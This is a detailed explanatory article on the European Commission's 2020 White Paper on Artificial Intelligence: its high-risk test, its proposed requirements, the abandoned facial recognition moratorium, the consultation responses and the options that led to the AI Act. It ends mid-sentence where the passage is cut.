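# The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI and the Preparation of an EU Law

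## How the Commission moved from ethics guidelines to a plan for legislation

On 19 February 2020, the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. This policy document proposed binding rules for "high-risk" artificial intelligence (AI) and a programme to attract investment in the technology. It did not cover military uses. Four years later, it led to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

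With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of national governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text before it becomes law. In a white paper, which comes before the proposal, the Commission sets out options and invites comments without binding itself or anyone else. Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's lead author, told Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that the 2020 paper was a first step to stimulate debate and gather feedback.

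### Voluntary guidelines first

Two years before the White Paper, the Commission had no plan for an AI law. Its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), had three aims: to increase investment and use, to prepare for changes in work and education, and to provide "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". For the third aim, the Commission promised ethics guidelines "as a first step". On legislation, it said only that it would watch developments and review existing rules "if necessary".

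The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect only in May 2018. According to Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, officials believed the GDPR would guard against the risks of AI, and they could hardly present it as outdated in the year it began to apply. Meanwhile, companies were publishing their own ethics codes and warning that regulation would push Europe further behind the United States and China.

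In June 2018 the Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people of whom about half came from industry and the rest from universities and civil society. The group published a draft of its guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. The group broke this down into seven requirements, which the Commission explained and endorsed in a policy statement, the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019):

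- **Human agency and oversight.** People can supervise the system, and can override it or decide against using it. The less oversight they have, the more testing the system needs.
- **Technical robustness and safety.** The system copes with errors and attacks, has a fall-back plan, and gives reproducible results.
- **Privacy and data governance.** People control the data about them, and developers deal with errors and bias in data before training a system on it.
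- **Transparency.** Developers log the system's decisions and document how they built it. Users know that they are dealing with AI and get an explanation of its decisions as far as one is possible.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers work against unfair bias and make the system accessible to people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** Developers consider effects on the environment, on society as a whole and on democratic processes.
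- **Accountability.** Auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

The requirements were voluntary for companies and covered every AI system, but the Commission wanted them to be stricter for systems that could do more harm. It observed that recommending an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than misdiagnosing a cancer.

### The turn to legislation in 2019

The expert group went further in its second report, published in June 2019, which made 33 recommendations on policy and investment. Smuha notes that this report attracted much less attention than the guidelines, although the group used it to ask for new legal safeguards. The group said that public bodies should have to follow the guidelines, and that the Commission should consider compulsory assessments, traceability and checks before use for private companies. It wanted a precautionary approach to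 applications that threatened substantial or "unacceptable" harm.

A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming President of the Commission, promised to "put forward legislation" on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. Her term began on 1 December 2019, and Fortune (2020) reported that she chose Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for digital policy, to coordinate the work. The White Paper came out on day 81, within the deadline, but it was a consultation document. The Commission did not propose legislation until April 2021.

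Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the finished law, attributes the Commission's change of mind to the legal gaps that the expert group had pointed out, civil society organisations' demands for mandatory rules, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. In her longer history of the Act, she writes more cautiously that nobody will ever know whether the group's recommendations prompted von der Leyen's announcement.

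The Commission gathered its own evidence later still. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, it invited organisations to try out the checklist that accompanied the guidelines, and more than 350 did so. They reported that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but, in many sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. Von der Leyen had made her promise when this trial was just starting, so its results cannot explain the decision to legislate, but they did help the Commission argue where a law should add to existing rules. The expert group continued with the voluntary approach and issued a final version of the checklist in July 2020.

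The Commission's other main argument concerned the single market, in which goods and services are supposed to move freely between EU countries. If each country wrote its own AI rules, a company might have to satisfy a different set in each, and the Commission saw "a real risk of fragmentation". The White Paper gave three examples. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules for harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. Denmark had launched the prototype of a Data Ethics Seal, and Malta had introduced a voluntary certification system.

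The German, Maltese and Danish schemes are weak evidence of fragmentation. The German one was a recommendation, the Maltese one was optional and the Danish one was a prototype, so none was a binding national law that blocked trade. But the fragmentation argument also served a legal purpose. The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows common rules for the sake of the internal market. The lawmakers kept the argument in the Act's opening recitals, where they state that certain member states "have already explored" national rules.

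### The leaked draft and the facial recognition ban

A draft of the White Paper reached the press in January 2020. In *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'*, a report for the news site Euractiv, Stolton counted five regulatory options. In *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, an assessment for the German think tank cep, Gasparotti and Harta (2020) counted three main options and treated the last two as additions that the Commission could combine with any of the three.

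| Option in the draft | What it involved | Assessment by Gasparotti and Harta |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | Developers who chose to meet set requirements could call their product trustworthy AI | Least burdensome, but perhaps not enough for safety and liability |
| Rules for public authorities and facial recognition | Impact assessments, data checks, redress and reporting for government bodies, on a Canadian model; possibly a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places | Appropriate for authorities, which have more power over people's rights; a full ban might hold back the technology in the EU |
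| Binding rules for high-risk AI | Requirements for dangerous applications, public or private | Broad and flexible, but a vague definition would tempt companies to play down their risks |
| Safety and liability | Amendments to existing laws on product safety, machinery, radio equipment and defective products | Closes known gaps without a separate AI law |
| Governance | National authorities to monitor and enforce the rules | Depends on funding, cooperation and common methods |

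The Commission already leaned towards a combination of the last three. Stolton understood the draft to treat an application as high-risk if it met either of two criteria, a sensitive sector or a dangerous effect, while Gasparotti and Harta understood it to require both. The published White Paper requires both, with exceptions.

Most of the attention went to one idea in the second option, a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places. The ban would have applied to companies and public bodies for perhaps three to five years, while researchers and officials worked out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. The Commission was considering exceptions for research and security, and the security exception could have been large, since the police are among the main users. Even so, a ban could have affected national plans. Germany wanted automatic facial recognition at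 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and France was planning a legal framework for its use in video surveillance.

The Commission already had doubts about the ban in the same draft, where it wrote that such a far-reaching measure "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". According to *European Commission Unveils Bold European Approach to AI Regulation* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, it preferred for the time being to make full use of the GDPR, which already restricts the processing of biometric data.

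The Commission dropped the idea of a ban that same month. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* describes a version dated 21 January 2020, four days after the leak by cep's dating, that did not mention a ban. That version also dropped the separate obligations for public administrations, a change that drew far less notice. Mayer Brown (2020), another law firm, linked the ban's removal to concerns that stakeholders voiced after the leak. People close to the process gave a different account in The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, a reprinted Financial Times report. One said that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the proposal. Another said that civil rights campaigners liked it and "the security community" opposed it. The insiders' account seems more likely, because four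 days is a short time for outside lobbying to work and the officials who wrote the draft had themselves argued against the ban.

Campaigners still saw a retreat. Stephanie Hare, a researcher on biometric technology, told the newspaper that the Commission had "got cold feet" and was risking civil liberties for profit. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* records further criticism on the day of publication. Instead of a ban, the final White Paper offered a public debate on when, if ever, such identification could be justified.

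### The February package and the "ecosystem of excellence"

The Commission published the White Paper together with a general communication on Europe's digital future, a strategy for data, and a report on safety and liability. The White Paper itself has two halves. The rules for high-risk AI belong to what the Commission called an "ecosystem of trust". The other half, the "ecosystem of excellence", concerns money, research and adoption, and it contains six numbered actions:

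1. Propose to the member states a revision of their Coordinated Plan on AI, a 2018 programme of some 70 joint measures, for adoption by the end of 2020.
2. Help to create centres of research excellence and testing centres that combine European, national and private money.
3. Support networks of universities that would recruit leading professors and offer master's programmes in AI.
4. Ensure that each member state has at least one digital innovation hub, an advice centre for smaller firms, with a high degree of specialisation in AI. Alongside this, start a €100 million pilot fund with the European Investment Fund in early 2020 to buy stakes in innovative AI companies.
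5. Set up a public-private partnership for AI, data and robotics.
6. Open talks with health care, rural administrations and public service operators, leading to an "Adopt AI" programme for public purchasing.

The Commission aimed for more than €20 billion of investment in AI per year over the following decade from companies, national governments and the EU combined, a target it had first set in 2018. That year, it estimated that public and private research spending on AI in the EU had been €4 to 5 billion in 2017, and it hoped for about €7 billion a year up to 2020. The Commission planned to contribute €1 billion a year from its own programmes, a twentieth of the target. The rest depended on companies and national governments, which it could encourage but not order to invest.

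To show why Europe needed the money, the Commission compared investment in 2016: €3.2 billion in Europe, €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The figures come from a report by the consultancy McKinsey. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission had given them as ranges and specified that they covered only private investment.

| Region | Range in the 2018 strategy (€ billion) | Figure in the White Paper (€ billion) |
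|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.4–3.2 | 3.2 |
| Asia | 6.5–9.7 | 6.5 |
| North America | 12.1–18.6 | 12.1 |

The Commission used the top of the range for Europe and the bottom for the other two regions. North America invested nearly four times as much as Europe according to the White Paper's figures, but about five and a half times as much if the midpoints of the ranges are used. The White Paper's comparison therefore understates the gap that the Commission wanted to close.

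Several of the six actions went ahead, some of them late. The Commission issued the revised Coordinated Plan in April 2021, about four months after its own deadline and on the same day as its proposal for the AI Act. The partnership for AI, data and robotics started in 2021, and the first large testing facilities, for sectors such as farming and health care, started in 2023.

By then investment policy was putting more emphasis on computing power. In July 2024, von der Leyen promised "AI Factories" in her programme for a second term. These would give start-ups access to supercomputers, though LexBlog called the concept undefined at the time. In February 2025 she announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, again mostly from other investors, with €20 billion of it for very large computing centres. Her July 2024 programme also included a European Competitiveness Fund for AI and other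 strategic technologies, but RTÉ reported that she left its size and financing open. The fund belongs to the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. In 2026 the EU's own spending on AI therefore still comes from the 2021–2027 budget, which governments were negotiating when the White Paper appeared.

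## The White Paper's proposed rules for high-risk AI

The Commission set out its plan for AI rules in section 5 of the White Paper, on the "ecosystem of trust". It started from the harms that AI can cause, looked for gaps in existing law, and then proposed new duties for a limited group of systems. It worded the plan cautiously, concluding that new legislation on AI "may be needed" and presenting most of the duties as things that a law "could" contain.

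### Harms and gaps in existing law

The European Commission considered both material harm, such as death, injury and damage to property, and immaterial harm, such as loss of privacy, limits on free expression and discrimination in access to jobs. Some of this harm comes from flawed design and some from biased data. For example, a system that learns mainly from data about men may work less well for women. The Commission cited a study of juvenile justice in Catalonia, which found that software for predicting reoffending can treat men and women, or nationals and foreigners, differently. It also cited a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that some facial analysis programs made few errors about the gender of lighter-skinned men but many about that of darker-skinned women. The Commission accepted that human decisions are biased too, but argued that a biased AI system can harm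 far more people, without the social controls that restrain human behaviour.

Some AI systems continue to learn after their release. The Commission wrote that developers of such systems may be unable to anticipate a discriminatory outcome, which then does not stem from a flaw in the original design. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, disagreed. It wrote in its opinion on the White Paper (EDPS, 2020) that developers can and must measure and correct bias while a system is running, just as they do during development. Under the Commission's reasoning, a company could more easily claim that no one was responsible for later discrimination.

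Much of this harm was already illegal. The European Commission's *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), the questions and answers that accompanied the package, gives the example of a biased recruitment system, which would break existing non-discrimination law. But the law was hard to enforce when systems were opaque. If nobody outside the company can tell how a system reached its decision, a rejected applicant has little chance of proving discrimination, and an authority may lack the means to check.

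The Commission found further gaps in product safety law, which it described in more detail in a companion document published the same day, the *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). EU safety rules covered software that came inside a product, such as a machine's control system. Outside a few sectors such as medical devices, it was unclear whether they also covered stand-alone software, such as an app that a device's owner downloads later. General safety law applied to products and not to services, so in principle it did not cover AI-based health, financial or transport services.

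The rules also focus on the risks present when a product goes on the market, although updates and machine learning can change how it behaves afterwards. The Commission considered requiring a new risk assessment after important changes, as railway law already does for modified vehicles. But it weakened its case by noting in a footnote that AI products do not have to keep learning after their release, and that in health care they normally stop. The EDPS added that ordinary software also gains new functions through upgrades, and regretted that the Commission had not explained why AI was different.

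The producer is responsible for the whole product, including any AI component, but responsibility is less clear if another party in the supply chain adds the AI after the sale. The concept of safety was also changing. Iceland had reported a children's smartwatch that could not itself injure a child but was so insecure that strangers could use it to track or contact the wearer. A connected fire alarm might fail to warn anyone if it lost its connection. The Commission also wanted safety law to mention mental health explicitly, thinking of elderly people who live with humanoid care robots.

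Victims might struggle to get compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, an EU law of 1985, producers must pay for the damage that a defective product causes even if they were not at fault. The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. A patient injured by a surgical robot might need an expert to analyse the algorithm and its data, at a prohibitive cost, and might not get access to either without the manufacturer's cooperation. The manufacturer could also argue that the defect arose only after the product went on the market, or that nobody could have discovered it at the time. Compensation is easier to get after a car accident, because compulsory motor insurance pays victims first and the insurer can then claim the money back from the manufacturer. The Directive does not require producers to have insurance.

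The European Commission left the choice of remedy open. It suggested clarifying how far the Directive covers software, and asked whether national laws should ease or reverse the burden of proof. For AI that exposes the general public to serious danger, such as driverless vehicles, drones and delivery robots, it asked whether to impose strict liability (a duty to compensate without proof of fault), possibly with compulsory insurance. This group differs from the White Paper's "high-risk" AI, which would include recruitment tools even though they do not endanger passers-by. The Commission saw no need to rewrite the liability rules completely, whereas Parliament proposed a separate liability law in October 2020.

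Most of these gaps concern product safety and liability, and the Commission could have closed them by amending those laws, so they are a weak argument for a separate AI law. The enforcement problem is a stronger argument because it affects many areas of law at once, and solving it requires rules on records and checks that few existing laws include. The EDPS found the link between the risks and any specific gap "unclear" and asked the Commission to explain it before proposing legislation.

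### The two-criteria test

The Commission gave no single definition of the AI it wanted to regulate. It named data and algorithms as the main elements, referred to two earlier definitions, and left the final wording to the future law. That wording would affect which systems the law covered. In *The EU's White Paper on AI*, MacCarthy and Propp (2020) pointed out that existing systems for predicting reoffending often rely on traditional statistics such as regression analysis. They recommended covering all high-risk automated decisions, whatever technique was used.

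Within AI, the new duties would in principle apply only to high-risk applications. An application would be high-risk if it met both of these criteria:

1. **Sector.** The application is in use in a sector where, given the activities typical of that sector, "significant risks can be expected to occur". The law would contain a complete list of such sectors, subject to periodic review. As examples, the Commission gave health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, which could include asylum, migration, border control, the courts, social security and employment services.
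2. **Use.** Within that sector, the application is "used in such a manner that significant risks are likely to arise". Relevant effects could include legal or similarly significant effects on the rights of a person or company, a risk of death, injury or significant damage, and effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.

Some uses of AI would be high-risk in every sector. The Commission named recruitment and other situations that affect workers' rights, as well as remote biometric identification and "other intrusive surveillance technologies". It added that it could consider specific applications affecting consumer rights. These were only examples, and legislators could have added more, whereas the list of high-risk sectors was meant to be closed.

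A hospital appointment scheduler meets the first criterion, because health care is on the list, but it fails the second. The Commission used this example and wrote that a flaw in such a system will "normally" not pose risks serious enough to justify legislation. The scheduler would therefore not be subject to new requirements. The word "normally" leaves room for a different answer if the software also decides which patients are treated first. Brookings' *The European Commission considers new regulations and enforcement for "high-risk" AI*, a commentary from the following week, similarly distinguishes scheduling software from an algorithm that allocates health care.

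A diagnostic system is used in healthcare, and a missed cancer can kill the patient, so it meets both criteria for high-risk AI. It would not necessarily face a separate set of procedures. Software for medical purposes already counts as a medical device under EU law, and the Commission wanted existing sector rules to keep governing what they already covered.

The sector test alone would treat CV-screening tools inconsistently. A public employment service might fall within a listed sector, while a supermarket chain that uses the same tool to choose its cashiers probably would not. The exception for recruitment removes this inconsistency by treating the tool as high-risk wherever an employer uses it, without applying the two criteria.

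The refusal of a credit card is harder to classify. Finance is not among the example sectors, so by those examples a bank's system fails the first criterion, however much a refusal affects the applicant. Yet later in the White Paper, the European Commission used the automated refusal of a credit card to illustrate human oversight of applications that "are all considered high-risk". Legislators could reconcile the two passages by adding finance to the list, as the Brookings commentary suggested, or by treating lending as one of the applications affecting consumer rights. The first seems more natural, since the Commission introduced its sectors with "for instance", but it never said which it intended. The final AI Act resolved the question: it lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

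Lenders were already facing such questions. In November 2019 a software developer complained that Apple's credit card discriminated against women, and the EDPS wrote that the system was too complex for the lender to demonstrate its fairness. New York's financial regulator was still investigating in June 2020. Poland's data protection authority already required lenders to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's rights, before using AI to judge creditworthiness.

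It was also unclear whether policing would count as high-risk. The European Commission named it as a high-risk case, along with health and transport, in its press release *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), but the White Paper does not include policing among its examples of public-sector areas.

In a further assessment for the think tank cep, Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann noted that the Commission had also not specified when a risk is "significant" or who would decide whether an application is high-risk. A developer who classified its own product would have an interest in choosing the lower-risk category, while an authority would need enough staff to examine large numbers of products. Other critics disliked the sharp division between high-risk and other applications, and the Commission later replaced its test for high risk.

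### Six types of requirement

High-risk applications would have to meet six types of requirements. The first concerns training data. Developers would have to use data broad enough to cover the situations in which the system could become dangerous. For a system that detects objects, the companion report recommended test data from poorly lit places as well as normal ones. Training data would also have to adequately represent people of different genders and ethnic origins to prevent discrimination. For privacy, the Commission relied mostly on the GDPR and the separate data protection law for the police.

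The second is **record-keeping**. Companies would keep records describing the data, how they selected it, and how they programmed, trained and tested the system, including what it is meant to optimise. In "certain justified cases" they would have to keep the data sets themselves. Authorities could ask for these records for a limited period, under arrangements to protect trade secrets. The Commission hoped the prospect of inspection would also make developers think about the rules earlier.

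Under the **information** requirement, suppliers would have to tell users what a system is for, under what conditions it works and how accurate they can expect it to be. People would also have to be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Under the fourth type, **robustness and accuracy**, a system would have to be accurate "or at least correctly reflect" its level of accuracy, so a system with mediocre accuracy might pass if its developer reported that accuracy honestly. It would also have to give reproducible results, cope with errors and resist attempts to manipulate it or its data. The Commission did not explain how a system that continues to learn could keep giving reproducible results.

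**Human oversight** could take several forms, depending on what the system does and whom it affects. The Commission described four:

| Form of oversight | The Commission's example |
|---|---|
| A person reviews and approves the output before it takes effect | Only a person may reject an application for social security benefits |
| The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards | An AI system refuses a credit card |
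| A person monitors the system while it runs and can intervene or switch it off | A driverless car has a stop button |
| Designers build limits into the system | A driverless car stops when visibility is too poor for its sensors |

Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann thought that an output which could cause death should always need prior human approval, while a later review might be enough in other cases. But the form of oversight also has to depend on the time available. A person can approve a diagnosis before it takes effect, but a driverless car has to brake before anyone could approve the decision, and for cars the Commission chose the third and fourth forms of oversight.

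The sixth type is "specific requirements" for **remote biometric identification**, but the Commission proposed none. It defined the practice as continuously identifying several people at a distance in a public space by checking their faces or other bodily traits against a database. The definition excludes authentication, such as an airport gate comparing a traveller's face with the passport photo. It also seems to exclude a single search for one face in an old recording, although such a search could still have fallen under "other intrusive surveillance technologies".

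The Commission then restated existing law. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify people, with limited exceptions, chiefly for substantial public interest and on the basis of EU or national law. Police forces come under different rules and must show that the processing is strictly necessary. Beyond that, the Commission promised only the "broad European debate" that had replaced the leaked draft's temporary ban. The EDPS still supported a moratorium and wanted it to cover automated recognition of gait, voice and other human traits, as well as faces, in public spaces.

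The list has much in common with the expert group's seven requirements, but it omits societal and environmental well-being. The EDPS thought that the requirements also mostly overlapped with the GDPR, although it found that the Commission's version of human oversight went further. However, the GDPR applies only to personal data, so most of these duties would have been new for a system that manages a power grid or steers a fruit-picking robot.

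### Who would comply and who would check

The Commission wanted to give each duty to whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. A developer can control the training data but has less influence over the system once it is in use, so duties for that phase would fall on the deployer, meaning the company or public body that uses the system. This division did not settle who would have to compensate anyone the system harmed.

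The rules would apply to everyone who provides AI products or services in the EU, including American companies that develop their systems at home. MacCarthy and Propp expected some companies to find it easier to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to maintain different versions of a product.

Before a high-risk system went on the market, it would undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. The Commission compared this with the testing of cars, cosmetics and toys. The assessment could include tests, inspections and certification, and assessors could examine the algorithm and the data used to develop it. For products that already undergo such checks, the AI requirements would become part of the existing procedure, while other applications might need a new one. Independent bodies appointed by the member states could carry out the assessments, as could foreign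 bodies under mutual recognition agreements. Small companies might get help from the digital innovation hubs.

The Commission recognised that assessors cannot easily verify in advance that a company will give its customers adequate information, and that a system that keeps learning might need repeated assessments. If a system failed an assessment because of its training data, the company would have to correct the fault, "for instance by re-training the system in the EU". The Commission did not explain why the company should retrain it there. According to MacCarthy and Propp, the technology industry was already worried about having to disclose source code and store data in Europe.

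A company could also pass the conformity assessment while its data protection impact assessment showed an unacceptable risk, or the reverse. The EDPS therefore asked for a cooperation mechanism between the authorities involved.

National authorities would continue to monitor systems after their release, using the company's records and, where appropriate, their own tests. These checks are particularly important for fundamental rights, because a system's effect on them depends on where and how somebody uses it. An assessor who examines a face-matching program in a laboratory cannot know which crowds it will scan. But the checks would require money and expertise, and the EDPS pointed to a survey in which most data protection authorities said they already had too few resources.

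For AI outside the high-risk category, the Commission kept the leaked draft's idea of a voluntary label. A company could choose to follow either the high-risk requirements or a similar set written for the label, and those requirements would become binding once it used the label. Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann warned that the scheme might not stay voluntary in practice if consumers came to expect the label. The EDPS worried instead that the label would be worth little, because developers had no technical standards for checking their systems consistently. The lack of standards was the more immediate problem in 2020, since consumers were unlikely to rely on a label without agreed criteria.

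The Commission proposed an EU-level network of national authorities to coordinate enforcement. The network would exchange information, issue guidance and advise on standards, perhaps with the help of an expert committee. Existing regulators for medicines, aviation, finance and data protection would keep their powers. Each country could give the new tasks to an existing regulator or create one for them. MacCarthy and Propp compared the arrangement to the enforcement of privacy law, which also depends mainly on national authorities.

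### What the Commission left out

The White Paper excludes military AI and measures against the criminal misuse of AI. It also proposes no outright bans, unlike the German Data Ethics Commission's scheme, which has a complete ban at its top level. Even the most intrusive application could in principle go on the market if it met the White Paper's requirements and complied with other laws.

The White Paper also proposes no rules for general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many tasks. Both criteria of the high-risk test concern a particular application's sector and use, and a company that supplies a general-purpose model may know neither. Its customer could turn the model into a high-risk application and would then have to answer for training data it had not chosen and might never have seen. The principle of giving each duty to the party best placed to control the risk suggests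 that the original developer should be responsible, but the Commission did not say what duties that developer would have when another company chose the high-risk use.

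## The public consultation, the July 2020 options and the law that followed

The European Commission opened a public consultation on 19 February 2020, the day it published the White Paper, and closed it on 14 June. Its online questionnaire covered the investment programme, the options for regulation, and safety and liability. The Commission received 1,215 contributions: 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society organisations, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others.

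### What the respondents wanted

A new law for AI had the most support, at 42% of respondents, according to Science Business (2020). Another 33% thought that changes to existing laws could deal with the problem, 3% were content with the law as it stood, and the remaining 22% had another opinion or none. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the full study that accompanied the proposed AI Act, reported that 16% of small and medium-sized firms considered current law sufficient, compared with 2% of academic and research institutions.

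Respondents disagreed more about how widely new duties should apply. According to Wahl (2020), in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, 42.5% wanted to limit them to high-risk AI and 30.6% were sceptical of such a limit. Among businesses, 54.6% favoured the limit. This does not show that a slim majority of companies wanted new legislation, as Science Business concluded, because a company that wanted no new law could still prefer a narrow one to a broad one.

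Of the respondents, 28% supported a general ban on remote biometric identification in public places, and 29% wanted EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it. About 20% would have allowed it under certain conditions, 6% saw no need for further rules, and 17% had no opinion. So 57% opposed its use under the rules of the time, either permanently or until the EU acted. The temporary ban that the Commission dropped in January would have met much of that demand.

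For high-risk systems, 62% of respondents wanted authorities to combine checks before and after release, and 3% wanted only checks afterwards. Assessment by an independent body had 28% support, and self-assessment by the developer had 21%. Businesses, unlike respondents overall, preferred self-assessment to an outside check. For AI that was not high-risk, 50.5% considered a voluntary label useful and 34% disagreed. On liability, 60.7% favoured revising the Product Liability Directive to cover the risks of certain AI applications.

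These percentages do not measure public opinion. Respondents chose to take part, each figure covers only those who answered that question, and an individual counted as much as an association with hundreds of members. About 90% were concerned that AI could breach fundamental rights, but people worried about AI are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire. The figures are more useful for comparing groups, because they show where the Commission could expect resistance.

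Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) analysed 6,667 free-text answers and 408 position papers from the consultation for the Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. At least 14% of small and medium-sized firms and 13% of large companies raised compliance costs in their papers. Companies that objected to the definition of AI mostly found it too broad, whereas civil society organisations tended to find it too narrow.

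### Objections to the two-criteria test

The German government objected that a test requiring both a risky sector and a risky use would miss dangerous uses outside the listed sectors. It also wanted more risk levels, as its Data Ethics Commission had proposed.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other firms in wholesale finance, saw the same gap as a competition problem. In its *Inception Impact Assessment* (2020), a reply to the Commission's next document, AFME warned that a company outside a listed sector could offer the same service with the same AI and ignore the new duties. It asked for "same activity, same risks, same rules". AFME also argued that finance was not a high-risk sector because it was already highly regulated. But if the rules depend on the activity, a bank that uses a high-risk application has to comply however the law classifies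 finance.

The White Paper's exceptions for recruitment and biometric identification closed part of the gap. They also showed that the sector criterion misclassified some uses the Commission already knew about, and legislators would have had to add an exception for each new case they found. However, a closed list of sectors would have let most companies see quickly that the law did not apply to them.

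Other critics questioned how the Commission understood risk. In its Opinion 4/2020, the EDPS asked for a more nuanced classification and wanted the law to protect communities and society as a whole, as well as individuals. The digital rights organisation Access Now wanted to start from rights instead. Its *Submission to the Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls for mandatory human rights impact assessments, public registers of AI systems, and bans on uses incompatible with fundamental rights, such as biometric mass surveillance. Assessing each system can reveal dangers that legislators did not foresee when writing their list, but it also creates work for the operators of harmless systems, which the Commission wanted to avoid.

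Business groups outside finance doubted that anyone could yet separate high-risk AI systems from the rest. The Japanese business federation Keidanren wrote in its *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* (2020) that the criteria were still very difficult to validate technically, and that a system should not count as high-risk if physical safety measures remove the danger. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2020) thought the Commission had not yet proved a general need for new rules across all sectors.

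National governments were divided too. In October 2020, Denmark and 13 other member states, including France, Spain and Poland but not Germany, published a joint paper that favoured soft law such as self-regulation and voluntary labelling. They wanted high-risk classification to be the exception and to be based on an objective method. The 14 countries had enough votes in the Council to block a law, so the Commission had good reason to keep the high-risk category small, even though many civil society groups wanted it to cover more.

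### The options of July 2020

The Commission published its inception impact assessment, a short list of legislative options, on 23 July 2020 and accepted comments until 10 September, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020). The Commission was already less committed to the White Paper's two-criteria test for high-risk AI, writing that such AI could be identified by those criteria or "could be otherwise defined".

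More than 130 comments arrived. The replies of AFME, Keidanren, the Dutch organisation ALLAI and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research centre, cover most of the range:

| Option | AFME | Keidanren | ALLAI | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Prefers technology-neutral rules, but accepts that the Commission may see gaps | – | – | Insufficient |
| 1. Soft law | Supports | Supports | For low-impact AI only | Insufficient |
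| 2. Voluntary label | Opposes | – | Supports for low-impact AI | Slightly better than soft law |
| 3a. Binding rules for one category, such as remote biometric identification | Possibly suitable | Wants clearer definitions and guidelines first | Supports | Too little protection |
| 3b. Binding rules for high-risk AI | Possibly suitable, if well defined | Premature | Supports | Better than 3a |
| 3c. Binding rules for all AI | Opposes | Opposes | – | Supports |
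| 4. A combination, depending on risk | Wants non-legislative tools considered as well | Wants measures chosen for each technology and sector | Wants 2, 3a and 3b together | – |

AFME and EPIC both criticised the voluntary label. AFME expected market pressure to make it compulsory in practice, and noted that customers would not learn why an application had no label. According to EPIC's *Feedback to the European Commission Inception Impact Statement* (2020), companies might charge more for labelled products, and people usually have no control over the most harmful uses. This lack of control is the more serious problem, because even a label that every buyer understood would not help someone whom the police select with a predictive algorithm. That person has not chosen the software and cannot switch to a labelled product.

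EPIC wanted binding rules for all AI because data that a company collects for a harmless purpose may later be used in a dangerous system. It cited a British contract that let the consultancy McKinsey reuse sensitive personal data, and the US Secret Service's purchase of phone location data that brokers had collected from ordinary apps. However, both cases concern the reuse of data, which a law can restrict without regulating every AI system. By contrast, Keidanren argued that AI that optimises a production process or saves energy often poses no risk to safety or rights, so uniform duties would only add costs.

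ALLAI's *Next phase of the European AI regulation process* proposes a compromise based on impact. Low-impact AI would come under soft law and voluntary labels, medium- and high-impact AI would have to meet binding requirements, and a few exceptionally powerful uses would face specific limits. ALLAI also wanted the impact on people and society, more than the technique, to determine what the law covers. Developers then could not escape the law by switching to a technique outside the legal definition. But this approach would need common criteria for measuring impact, which ALLAI left to be worked out.

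### Why the Commission chose "Option 3+"

In the 2021 impact assessment, the Commission rearranged the options. Soft law became part of the scenario in which the EU passed no AI law. The voluntary label became Option 1, and a new Option 2 consisted of separate laws for particular sectors or uses. Option 3 was a single law with binding rules for high-risk AI. Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, and Option 4 extended the binding rules to all AI.

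The Commission rejected the label as the main instrument because nobody could predict how many companies would adopt it, and because it would not give users rights they could enforce in court. Separate laws would tend to come only after problems had appeared, and might contradict each other. Rules for all AI would cost by far the most in total but add little trust, since most of the additional systems they covered did not depend on trust. That left Option 3 and Option 3+, which added voluntary codes that cost nothing to companies that ignored them.

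The Commission chose codes of conduct over a label for low-risk AI, even though 14 governments supported labelling. This was partly because a label could be too expensive for small firms, would need standards for a very large number of systems, and might be confused with the CE mark that high-risk products would carry.

The Commission also gave up the two-criteria test. It explained in a footnote that broad sectors are "not really helpful" for identifying dangerous uses: document management in the courts is low-risk, although justice is a sensitive sector, and a high-risk use can occur in a sector that seems harmless. This was essentially the German and AFME objection. In place of the test, it proposed two routes into the high-risk category:

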